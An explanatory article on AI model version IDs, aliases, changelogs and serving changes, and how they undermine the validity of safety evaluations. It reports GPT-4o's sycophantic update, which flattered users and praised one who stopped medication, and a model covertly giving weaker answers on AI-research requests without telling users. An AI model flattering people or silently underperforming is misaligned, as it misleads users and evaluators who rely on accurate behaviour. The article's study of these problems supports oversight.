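# Pinned AI model versions, public changelogs and duties to announce updates

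## What a model version is and why a safety check depends on it

A model version is one particular state of an AI model that its developer offers under a name. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their largest language models on their own servers or those of cloud companies, and customers use them over the internet without holding a copy. Customers select a model by name, but the developer decides which version that name refers to and can change it overnight. To keep such changes manageable, developers have adopted practices from ordinary software, including numbered or dated names, public lists of changes and advance warning of withdrawals.

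These names matter to governments because some governments now test the models. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated the most advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A body like this is a verifier, meaning that it checks whether a model has the properties claimed for it. Its findings apply to the version it tested, but developers keep changing their models, sometimes without saying so. A legal duty to announce updates might turn these changes into a finite list that a verifier in another country could check. That depends largely on what counts as an entry, which in turn depends on how a model produces a reply.

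### From a request to a reply

When a customer's program sends a question to a model, the request goes to an endpoint, an address at which the provider answers requests. The request includes a model ID, a short name such as claude-opus-4-6 that specifies which model should answer. A router (traffic-directing software) picks the machines that will process the request. In a consumer app, the provider also puts a system prompt before the user's words, a set of standing instructions about tone, length or what to refuse. Businesses that build directly on the endpoint mostly write their own. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, may screen the question and the answer, and block either.

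Then come the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Training adjusts these numbers over a long period and the developer saves them as it goes. Each saved state is a checkpoint, and what the public eventually uses is one of them. From the question and the weights, the machines compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula: a token *i* with score *z* has, at a setting *T* called the temperature, the probability

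$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high temperature spreads it across more tokens. The model adds the sampled token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the reply is complete. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the token probabilities at temperature 1. Outsiders can run statistical tests on them to check whether the model has changed.

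That leaves numerical precision, meaning how many bits the machines use for each number, and the hardware. Both matter because computers round. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order of addition affects the result, and on a shared server that order depends on how many customers' requests the machine is processing together. Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, a customer who asks the same question twice can get two different answers because traffic was heavier the second time.

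Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much a model's results vary when its weights stay the same. They ran four small open models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one reasoning model in the common 16-bit format, accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME'24, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. On a larger set of problems it was about 1 point. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because AIME'24 has only thirty problems and a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of the variation. Engineers can also force a fixed order of addition, but this makes matrix multiplication roughly 20% slower and does not carry over from one chip design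 to another (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). For most services, then, "the same version" has to mean the same spread of likely answers rather than the same words every time.

The serving stack is everything around the weights, from the system prompt to the chips, and faults in it can cause much larger errors than rounding does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's infrastructure in August and September that year. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. A misconfiguration on one family of chips made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A rewrite of the sampling code exposed a compiler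 bug that could exclude the most probable token from sampling. The model sold under the same name also behaved differently depending on the seller. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

### Three meanings of "version"

The narrowest definition of a model version is a set of weights, so two services run the same version if they load the same weights. A broader definition adds the configuration, such as the system prompt, the temperature and how much the model reasons before it answers. The broadest covers the whole deployed product, including its router, classifiers, serving code, hardware and how the app handles the user's conversation.

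Developers switch between these senses depending on what they are releasing. OpenAI called the safety document for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build the systems around the models. For models on its own servers, Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration under a given model ID will not change. The promise does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and updates to these may shift behaviour slightly.

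Product names do not reliably follow any of the three senses. On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a second model under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the American and British institutes that tested it had to call it "upgraded", as in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the previous one in its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work service. Both models are called GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them only by month. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions by product but one by weights. They share an underlying model, as Ticong (2026) noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, but vetted researchers can use Mythos for work that the generally available Fable blocks.

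Counting shows how much the choice matters. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the tool and dated each one. The following lists use those dates to cover one model, Opus 4.6, over March and April.

| What counts as a version | Changes | Entries on the list |
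|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | None | 1 |
| Weights with configuration | Less reasoning by default from March 4, more again from April 7; an extra line in the system prompt from April 16 to April 20 | 5 |
| Whole product | The same, plus a fault from March 26 to April 10 that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 7 |

There were at least seven changes, since that count includes only those Anthropic judged relevant to the complaints. The tool's release numbers went from 2.1.101 on April 10 to 2.1.116 on April 20. A list of weights is short enough for a foreign office to keep in a spreadsheet, while a list of whole products grows daily and could never be completed if it had to record hardware and server load. But the list of weights would have shown no changes during a period when the product's users noticed many.

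### A test in March, a report in June

An institute in one country might test a model made in another by sending it several thousand requests in March, and report that the model almost always refuses to help with a certain kind of attack. In June, an official reads the report and wants to know whether to rely on it. The finding still applies only if a good deal has stayed the same since March.

- The weights behind the name. If the institute tested before release, the developer must also have shipped the checkpoint that the institute saw. This often fails. Britain's institute received "an early snapshot" of an Anthropic model in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI's own danger tests for its o1 model used an earlier checkpoint than the released one, on the account that the blogger thezvi quoted in *The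 o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.
- The system prompt. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code on April 16 asked for at most 25 words between steps, and in one evaluation it lowered performance by 3%. Worse things can get in. The chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues report; its maker xAI blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once.
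- The amount of reasoning and the sampling settings.
- The safety classifiers, and the class of customer to whom they apply.
- Numerical precision. Providers can save money by storing the weights in fewer bits, and ordinary quality checks may miss the damage. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them the quality of the text held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. These were small models (about 7 billion weights at most) with other language models as judges, so the numbers say little about the size of the effect in a commercial flagship.
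- The router, the serving code and the hardware, at least closely enough that the spread of answers has not moved. Whether the batching of requests can shift refusals by itself is still a matter for experiment, as *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) acknowledges.

Few findings depend on everything in the list. If the institute had reported that the model *can* plan the attack once its safeguards are off, that result would still hold after a new classifier was added in May. The finding that the product *will not* help is much more fragile, because it depends on every layer of the stack. For a related reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asks companies to report tests both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is not yet very capable, and testing only the safeguarded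 product cannot show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. A developer's own document can also mix configurations. For the August models, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use and without system-level safeguards, and its capability tests at the maximum reasoning setting. A reader in June would have to know which configuration resembles what people are using.

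An institute that tested Opus 4.6 through Claude Code on March 30, 2026 would have tested it with both reduced reasoning and the memory fault. That combination ended on April 7, so a reader in June could not reproduce it by opening the app. An institute that sent the same questions directly to Anthropic's endpoint on the same day would have seen neither problem, since Anthropic found no effect there. Both institutes would have tested the same weights and put the same model name on their reports.

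### Who needs the information, and when

Chauvin and colleagues name three groups that rely on a model staying the same, and their needs differ. To repeat an experiment, researchers need the old model state to remain available and its label to be exact. They can't assume the label is exact, since OpenAI cautions that the scores it prints for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the values at launch. Businesses that build on a model can accept changes if they hear of them early enough to test their own software, and the provider has a commercial reason to tell them.

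The verifier's position is more awkward, because it may be checking the company that supplies its information. Unannounced changes matter more to it than announced ones, and it may be unable to check for them itself. In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency was discussing Mythos Preview with Anthropic but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's institute tested that model, but five months later it had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Its director wrote to a parliamentary committee that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had pre-release access, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. A verifier in that position knows that a new model exists but has a report only on the previous one.

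The usefulness of a notice depends on its timing. Notice before a change lets a verifier test the new version before its public release and gives everyone else time to finish work on the old one. Companies already give advance notice when they withdraw a model. Notice on the day of a change, like OpenAI's page of August 6, at least gives the date after which old findings need rechecking. Notice afterwards lets people reinterpret results they already have. The Claude Code case included both same-day and later notice. A message inside the tool explained the cut in default reasoning when it happened, and company executives later pointed to entries in the public changelog, the dated list of changes, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. The full explanation came on April 23, seven weeks after the first change.

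Any duty of advance notice is hard to apply to faults, because a developer cannot announce what it does not know. Anthropic deployed new code to its servers on August 25 and 26, 2025, and a rule could have required it to announce those deployments beforehand. But the company discovered that the code corrupted replies only after users complained, and on September 12 it was still adding affected models to the incident page *Model output quality* (2025) on its status site.

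## Pinned versions and moving aliases

A deliberate change of model is easier to follow than a fault because the developer has to decide what to call the new model. It can give the new model a new ID and leave the old ID pointing to the old model, or it can keep the same ID and point it to the new model. Providers do both, sometimes for the same product, and the ID often doesn't show which they have done.

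### How a name resolves to a model

When a request arrives, the provider's software in effect looks up its model ID in a table and sends the request to machines that have loaded the matching model. The ID is a pinned version, or snapshot, if the provider promises never to change that row of the table, and a moving alias if the provider changes the row whenever a newer version is ready. The customer's program keeps running after such a change without edits, which makes aliases convenient but the change easy to miss.

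The ID gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a traditional snapshot ID. It consists of a product name and a date, August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). A researcher who prints the full ID tells her readers which version of GPT-5 she used.

OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini, the short name for a small voice model, is a moving alias. The model's first snapshot had an ID ending in 2025-10-06. On December 15, 2025, OpenAI published a second, ending in 2025-12-15, which customers could request by its full name. On January 13, 2026, 29 days later, OpenAI moved the alias to the new snapshot and gave the old one's ID for anyone who still needed it. Each snapshot had its own ID, so testers had four weeks to compare the two on the same questions before the alias moved. On the same day, OpenAI also moved sora-2, the alias for its video model, to a snapshot dated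 December 8 that the changelog had not mentioned before. Sora customers could still go back to the old snapshot, but the changelog had given them no chance to test the new one before the switch.

The alias chat-latest tracks a consumer product instead of a line of models. OpenAI released it on May 5, 2026 and described it as pointing to the Instant model then used in ChatGPT. Further entries followed on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, at intervals of 23, 27, 43 and 62 days. In every entry, OpenAI warns that it will update the underlying model regularly and recommends something else for production use. No entry gives a dated ID for the model behind the alias, so after the June model replaced the May one, customers who had tested the May model had no published name they could use to request it.

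What chat-latest follows has changed too. Until June it stood for ChatGPT's Instant model. From August it stood for the latest model available to subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans, and in October OpenAI added the Business and Enterprise plans. A tester who compared chat-latest in June with chat-latest in August may have compared two product lines and not two versions of one. OpenAI's earlier aliases of this type, such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest, at least had a generation number in them. (Confusingly, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in these entries, although it behaves as an alias.)

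A safety institute still has some reason to test chat-latest, since it is probably the closest endpoint to what the public uses in ChatGPT. The institute would have to record the date of its test along with the name, because the name alone doesn't show which version was tested. With a label such as "chat-latest on June 30, 2026", a reader can use the changelog to place the test between two updates.

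OpenAI also offers approved cybersecurity researchers two aliases, gpt-daybreak-blue-latest and gpt-daybreak-red-latest. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access that OpenAI has approved. Two organisations that send the same ID at the same time may therefore reach different models.

### Names without dates

Readers could usually tell a snapshot from an alias because the snapshot's ID included a date. Among Anthropic's older IDs, for example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the date beginning with the 4.6 generation. An ID such as claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format as the older aliases, but it is itself a snapshot and doesn't point to a dated ID. If Anthropic updates the model, the new version gets a new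 ID.

Anthropic made this promise before it dropped dates from its model IDs. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Anthropic release notes*, mentioned that Anthropic had promised to change the ID claude-3-haiku-20240307 after any update to the model. Now that the IDs have no dates, the promise also usefully stops Anthropic from selling two models under one version number, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

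If a March report and a June report both give the model ID claude-sonnet-4-6, a reader can infer that the weights and configuration were the same, provided that Anthropic kept its promise not to change them under that ID. The promise does not cover the rest of the serving stack, which may have changed. The ID also does not show when the model was released, and the promise does not apply to claude-sonnet-4-5.

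Some developers concluded that Anthropic had ended version pinning. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists a post by the user baobabKoodaa on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the title "Anthropic no longer allows you to fix to specific model version". MindTickleBytes' *Yesterday's AI vs. Today's AI?*, an AI-written article from May 2026, repeated the claim and compared Claude to a set menu whose dishes the chef changes at will. The claim is wrong about what Anthropic promises, and Anthropic's documentation describes it as a common misconception. Part of the complaint was that Sonnet 4.6 formatted its answers more rigidly than its predecessor, but that is a difference between two model IDs, which pinning could not prevent. The mistake is understandable because one generation earlier, a name in the same format was an alias.

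OpenAI has moved in the same direction with less explanation. Its reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives gpt-6-astra as the default snapshot and as the only entry in a list of all available "snapshots and aliases". Above the list, OpenAI explains in general terms that snapshots let customers lock in one version so that behaviour stays consistent. This suggests that gpt-6-astra is pinned, but the list doesn't mark which IDs are snapshots and which are aliases, and OpenAI does not add, as Anthropic does, that the weights behind the short name will never change. If OpenAI published a dated Astra snapshot next month, gpt-6-astra could become an alias for it, as gpt-realtime-mini was, and the list would need only one more line to stay accurate. Readers can infer that OpenAI offers one version of Astra at present, but not that it has only ever offered one or that it will keep this one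 under this name. Even a firm promise about versions would still allow repairs under the same ID. On September 25, 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images and kept both IDs.

xAI uses the short form in the opposite sense. Its general rule, as xAI explains it, is that the bare model name is an alias for the latest stable version, a name ending in "-latest" is an alias for the latest version of any kind, and only a name with a date is fixed. xAI recommends the aliases to most users. At Google a short name stands for a specific stable model, but Google promises only that stable models "usually don't change".

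The names claude-sonnet-4-6, grok-4.7, gemini-3.8-flash and gpt-6-astra have the same form, but each comes with a different commitment. A foreign office could not compile an accurate list of versions by applying one simple rule to the names, because Anthropic's dateless names are fixed and xAI's are aliases.

### What the providers promise

Google gives the most definite notice of an alias moving. It promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name such as gemini-flash-latest. This promise can be hard to keep when launching a new model. According to its changelog (Google, 2026), Google released gemini-3.5-flash on May 19, 2026, and put it behind gemini-flash-latest the same day. Two weeks' notice would have required an email on May 5, before the model was generally available. The email also reaches only customers, so a verifier would need an account.

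On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which resells OpenAI's models among others, customers decide whether a version is fixed by choosing an upgrade policy for each "deployment" of a model they set up. Microsoft describes three policies. The deployment can upgrade once a new default version becomes available, upgrade only when its current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. According to a separate Microsoft guide, deployments on the first policy then switch within two weeks of the change, so customers know the period in which the model will change but not the day. They can look up the current version at any time. When a version retires, a deployment on either upgrade policy moves to a newer one, while a deployment that has opted out stops working and returns errors, which is better for a tester because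 an error can't be mistaken for a result.

Amazon's Bedrock service puts the developer's name before the model's, as in openai.gpt-6-astra. On one of its two endpoints, the ID also needs a prefix such as "us." or "global.", according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The prefix determines the regions in which Amazon may process the request and does not affect the version. Because sellers use different naming conventions, one snapshot can have several names. The version of Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 1, 2025 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 at Anthropic, claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0 on Bedrock. A list of versions drawn from all three sellers would need to match these names to avoid counting the model three times.

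xAI's notice has varied. On July 29, 2026, according to xAI's *Release Notes* (2026), the company announced that grok-voice-latest would move to a new model on August 5. When the next voice model came out on October 14, the alias moved the same day. An xAI alias can also differ from the model it points to in more than name, because xAI's *Inference API* allows aliases their own default amount of reasoning. Two IDs for the same weights might then produce different answers to a customer who leaves that setting alone.

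Resellers add their own aliases. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, offers ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest. This alias always points to the newest Claude Opus, even though every current Claude ID is fixed. OpenRouter warns that the version can change at any time and recommends the specific model's name for reproducible results. It also adjusts requests to keep them working. If a customer has turned reasoning off and the alias moves to a model that requires it, OpenRouter turns reasoning on at the lowest level the model accepts.

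| Provider | Fixed name | Alias | Notice before the alias moves | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15; for Astra, only gpt-6-astra | gpt-realtime-mini; chat-latest | Changelog entry on the day | A specific version, with consistent behaviour |
| Anthropic | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929; claude-sonnet-4-6 | claude-sonnet-4-5 and others before 4.6 | No period given | Weights and configuration, but not router, classifiers or sampling |
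| Google (Gemini API) | gemini-3.8-flash | gemini-flash-latest | Two weeks, by email | A specific stable model that "usually" doesn't change |
| Microsoft (Azure) | A deployment with automatic upgrades off | A deployment with automatic upgrades on | At least two weeks before the default changes | The chosen version until it retires |
| AWS (Bedrock) | anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6 | None for Claude | Does not arise for Claude | For Claude, the same as Anthropic's |
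| xAI | Model name with a date | Bare name; name ending in "-latest" | For grok-voice-latest, a week in July 2026 and none in October | A release that xAI will not update |
| OpenRouter | The specific model's name | ~anthropic/claude-opus-latest | None | The response includes the name of the model used |

Only Anthropic specifies what is fixed and what can change. The others promise a "version" or a "release" without saying whether that includes default settings or safety classifiers.

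### Names that outlive their models

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires the model, and what happens to later requests varies. Google says that requests for a retired model on Google Cloud typically return an error. On the Gemini API, Google's other service for developers, the old name sometimes keeps working but points to a different model.

On February 26, 2026, Google announced in its changelog that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9. It shut the model down that day and redirected the ID to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, a change the announcement had not mentioned. An alias can also point to an ID that is later redirected. Since January 21, gemini-pro-latest had pointed to gemini-3-pro-preview, the ID that Google redirected on March 9.

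Preview names come with a warning that they are temporary, but on October 8 Google also redirected two stable names, the kind it recommends for production. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for 56 days, and Google's changelog has no earlier warning of either change. An institute that tested gemini-3.7-flash in September and ran the same code again on October 9 would have tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, because the older model was no longer available. It might have mistakenly reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had improved or that its safeguards had weakened.

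Redirection has a legitimate purpose, because it keeps products running when customers forget to update them. xAI also redirects requests, and has shown that this can be done without misleading anyone. On September 2 it announced that requests for the image model grok-imagine-image-quality would go to a newer model from November 2, and responses through xAI's own software kit now include the newer model's name. Customers can see the substitution if they check that field, but not if they record only the ID they sent.

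### One ID, two models

Even on a single day, different models can answer requests sent to the same ID. Several current Claude models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and another Claude model may then answer it. This fallback is optional for developers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request normally comes back marked as a refusal, but a developer who switches fallback on can let Anthropic choose the substitute or name up to three from a permitted list. The response then includes the ID of the model that answered. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, so outsiders can identify the substitute only by triggering a refusal. For about an hour after a fallback, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute.

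In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on unless the user turns it off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists which model takes over. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 go to the older Opus 4.8. Certain biology requests to Opus 5.5, and some requests about building large language models, go to Opus 5. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Users see a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they switch back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a document can trigger the switch when the user's question would not.

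For an evaluation, the effect is simple to write down. Let *r* be the share of test questions that the classifiers decline, *a* the success rate of the requested model on the questions it answers, and *b* the success rate of the substitute on the declined ones. If refusals count as failures, the score without and with fallback is

$$S_{\text{without}}=(1-r)\,a \qquad\qquad S_{\text{with}}=(1-r)\,a+r\,b$$

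Suppose the classifiers decline 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the requested model solves 60% of the rest, and the substitute solves 40% of the declined tasks. The score is 48% without fallback and 56% with it. Both scores correctly describe a service, but neither measures what the requested model could have done with the declined tasks, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

The UK AI Security Institute had to build this distinction into Inspect, its software for running evaluations. For every reply, Inspect logs the model that the tester requested and the model that answered, and it counts the substitutions in each test item. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also warns that a refusal typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a real failure at the task, and describes a setting that stops the test item instead. The fallback option works only on Anthropic's own endpoint. On Amazon's,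 Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect ignores the option and issues a warning. Two institutes that ran the same command against the same model through different sellers could therefore get the 56% and the 48%.

Under the early 2026 safeguards in its *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI also rerouted some requests from its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when monitors detected suspicious activity. Request logs showed which model had answered, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI expected to extend the notice to its other apps within days. For its current specialist cybersecurity models, OpenAI instead returns an error for flagged API requests and may suspend the customer's access. A tester then loses some data but doesn't get a result that mixes two models.

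When a developer substitutes another model, users can at least record its name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly redirected risky biology and cybersecurity requests, but for some work on developing advanced language models it had Fable itself give a weaker answer without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the affected requests would be concentrated among the questions used to test AI research ability, so such a test would have underestimated the model with no sign that anything was wrong. After criticism, Anthropic made these safeguards visible, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported the next day, and its documentation now lists this kind of work among the reasons for a refusal. Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around, which gives developers a reason to keep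 some of what happens behind a model ID private.

### Why a name proves nothing about the weights

All of these arrangements rely on text that the provider writes. The customer sends a model ID, and the provider's software chooses the machines and fills in the model name on the response. The customer cannot use either name to verify which weights produced the response.

Users have a better test for a model that anyone can download. They can compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with a published one. Customers of a hosted model never have the file, so they can't run this test. Even if Anthropic published a hash for claude-sonnet-4-6, it would show only that Anthropic had committed to a particular file, and an outsider would still not know whether the server that answered her question had loaded it.

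A version label can also be accurate but misleading, as the name Sonnet 4 was for the requests misrouted in August 2025. A provider that lowered a model's numerical precision could likewise argue that it was serving the same model.

A name is therefore a promise, and some promises are easier than others to prove broken. Anthropic's is specific. Changing the weights behind claude-sonnet-4-6 would break it, and an employee or auditor with access to the servers could establish that the weights had changed. Google's "usually" commits it to very little. But an outsider with access only to the endpoint would struggle to prove a breach even by Anthropic. If she notices claude-sonnet-4-6 refusing less often in June than in March, the most likely cause, according to Anthropic's documentation, is an update to the surrounding infrastructure. That may well be true, and she can't rule it out from the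 ID.

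## What public changelogs record and what they miss

A developer who suspects a change behind an unchanged ID can check the provider's changelog. OpenAI keeps a fairly thorough one for developers. Each entry is dated, labeled as a feature, update, fix or announcement, and usually lists the affected model IDs and endpoints. Between January 9 and November 5, 2026, OpenAI published just over a hundred entries, most of them about prices, account settings, new tools and new models. Only thirteen report that OpenAI had replaced, repaired or sped up what was behind an existing ID. In nine of those, it pointed an alias, such as chat-latest, to a different model. In the other four, it changed something but kept the model's name.

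| Date in 2026 | Model IDs | What OpenAI changed | Time since the model's release | Weights | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 9 | gpt-image-1.5, chatgpt-image-latest | Image edits had run at high fidelity even when the customer chose low | 24 days | Not mentioned | None |
| February 3 | gpt-5.2, gpt-5.2-codex | Replies about 40% faster | 54 and 20 days | Unchanged | None |
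| March 13 | gpt-5.4 | A "small bug" in the image encoder | 8 days | Not mentioned | "No action is required" |
| September 25 | gpt-6-sol, gpt-6-luna | A bug in image encoding that had degraded image understanding | 3 days | Not mentioned | Rerun evaluations that use images |

OpenAI mentioned the weights only in February, when it said it had sped up its inference stack, the software and machines that run the model, and added, "Model and model weights are unchanged." A verifier who believes this can leave her list of weights as it is, but she can't be sure that last month's refusal rates still hold. Some ways of making a model faster leave its answers alone, but others, such as calculating with fewer bits, can change them. A performance optimisation caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Anthropic's model outputs in 2025. OpenAI did not explain which method it had used.

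The two repairs to image encoding are harder to classify. An image encoder converts a picture into numbers that the language model can process, and it is usually a neural network with its own weights. When OpenAI "updated" the encoder in March, it may have installed new weights or corrected the code that prepares the picture. Customers can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the update would have broken a promise like Anthropic's never to change the weights behind an ID.

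"No action is required" is reasonable advice for a customer whose software will keep running, but poor advice for an institute that had tested GPT-5.4 on images during the model's first week. By September OpenAI was recommending that customers rerun their evaluations, and it named computer use, in which a model reads screenshots and operates a computer, among the tasks that would improve. An institute that tested GPT-6 Sol on computer use on September 23 may well have tested an impaired model and underestimated its ability. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

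Neither entry gives the size of the improvement, a test score from before or after, or the date the fault began. OpenAI also didn't give the repaired models new IDs. Two reports on gpt-6-sol, one based on tests from September 24 and one from September 26, would use the same label for two systems that process images differently. OpenAI had good reason not to create a new ID, since customers would have had to edit their programs to get rid of the bug. But it could have printed a build number beside the existing ID without requiring customers to change anything.

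A model with a dated ID can also gain features. On August 20, OpenAI began to offer transparent backgrounds for gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, a snapshot four months old. In March, it had let the Sora video models make clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI logged these changes as product features, and customers presumably welcomed them, but they changed what an existing ID could do.

Some kinds of change hardly appear in changelogs. Since November 2024 OpenAI has labelled only three entries as fixes, all of them in 2026 and all about images. It almost certainly made repairs that affected text in those two years too, but it probably logs a repair only when it expects customers to notice. None of the 2026 entries records a change in what an existing model refuses, the behaviour a safety institute is most likely to have measured. OpenAI described its rerouting of suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests on its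 cyber safety page, so a verifier who relied on the changelog alone would have missed it.

### What 143 changelogs contain

Researchers at The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises the results. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Systemic risk here means harm on a very large scale, which the most capable or most widely used models might cause. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, and found that 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

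The researchers appear to have assessed risk by type of update, so the first figure, 61.1%, is the share of updates that belong to a potentially risky type. Nobody measured how many of them made a model more dangerous. An update counts as potentially risky if it adds a feature, extends a capability or reaches more people. Their examples of updates that should trigger a full risk assessment are a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, and the launch of a Gemini app for iPhones. The iPhone app may not have changed the model at all, but it brought the model to more users, which counts as a source of risk under the European rules.

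The reported figures of 61.1% and 4.8% cannot be shares of 143 updates, because no whole number out of 143 gives either percentage. For example, 87 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The study refers to both "143 changelogs" and "143 GPAI model updates" (GPAI is the Act's abbreviation for general-purpose AI), and its percentages may use some other base, such as a count of separate changes within each entry. This hardly affects the conclusion that safety updates were rare and new features common, but it matters to anyone using the study to estimate how long an official list of updates would be. Taken at face value, 143 items over sixteen months is about nine a month for all five developers together. OpenAI alone published about ten entries a month in 2026, though most would not interest a verifier.

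Relying on developers' own descriptions also limits the study. A changelog entry contains only what the developer knew and chose to write, so a retrained model described as a minor improvement in tone may be classified as low-risk regardless of its effect on users. The benchmark results the researchers collected suggest that updates in this period were often far from minor. Compared with the initial releases, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning.

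### When users noticed first

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with one that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. CNN reported that when a user said they had stopped taking medication and had a spiritual awakening, the chatbot answered that it was proud. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually full account of how this happened.

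OpenAI had changed the model's weights by repeating its post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw language model into an assistant by rewarding the answers it prefers. Among other changes, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

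OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. Such updates were routine. In the year since GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training, without changing the product name.

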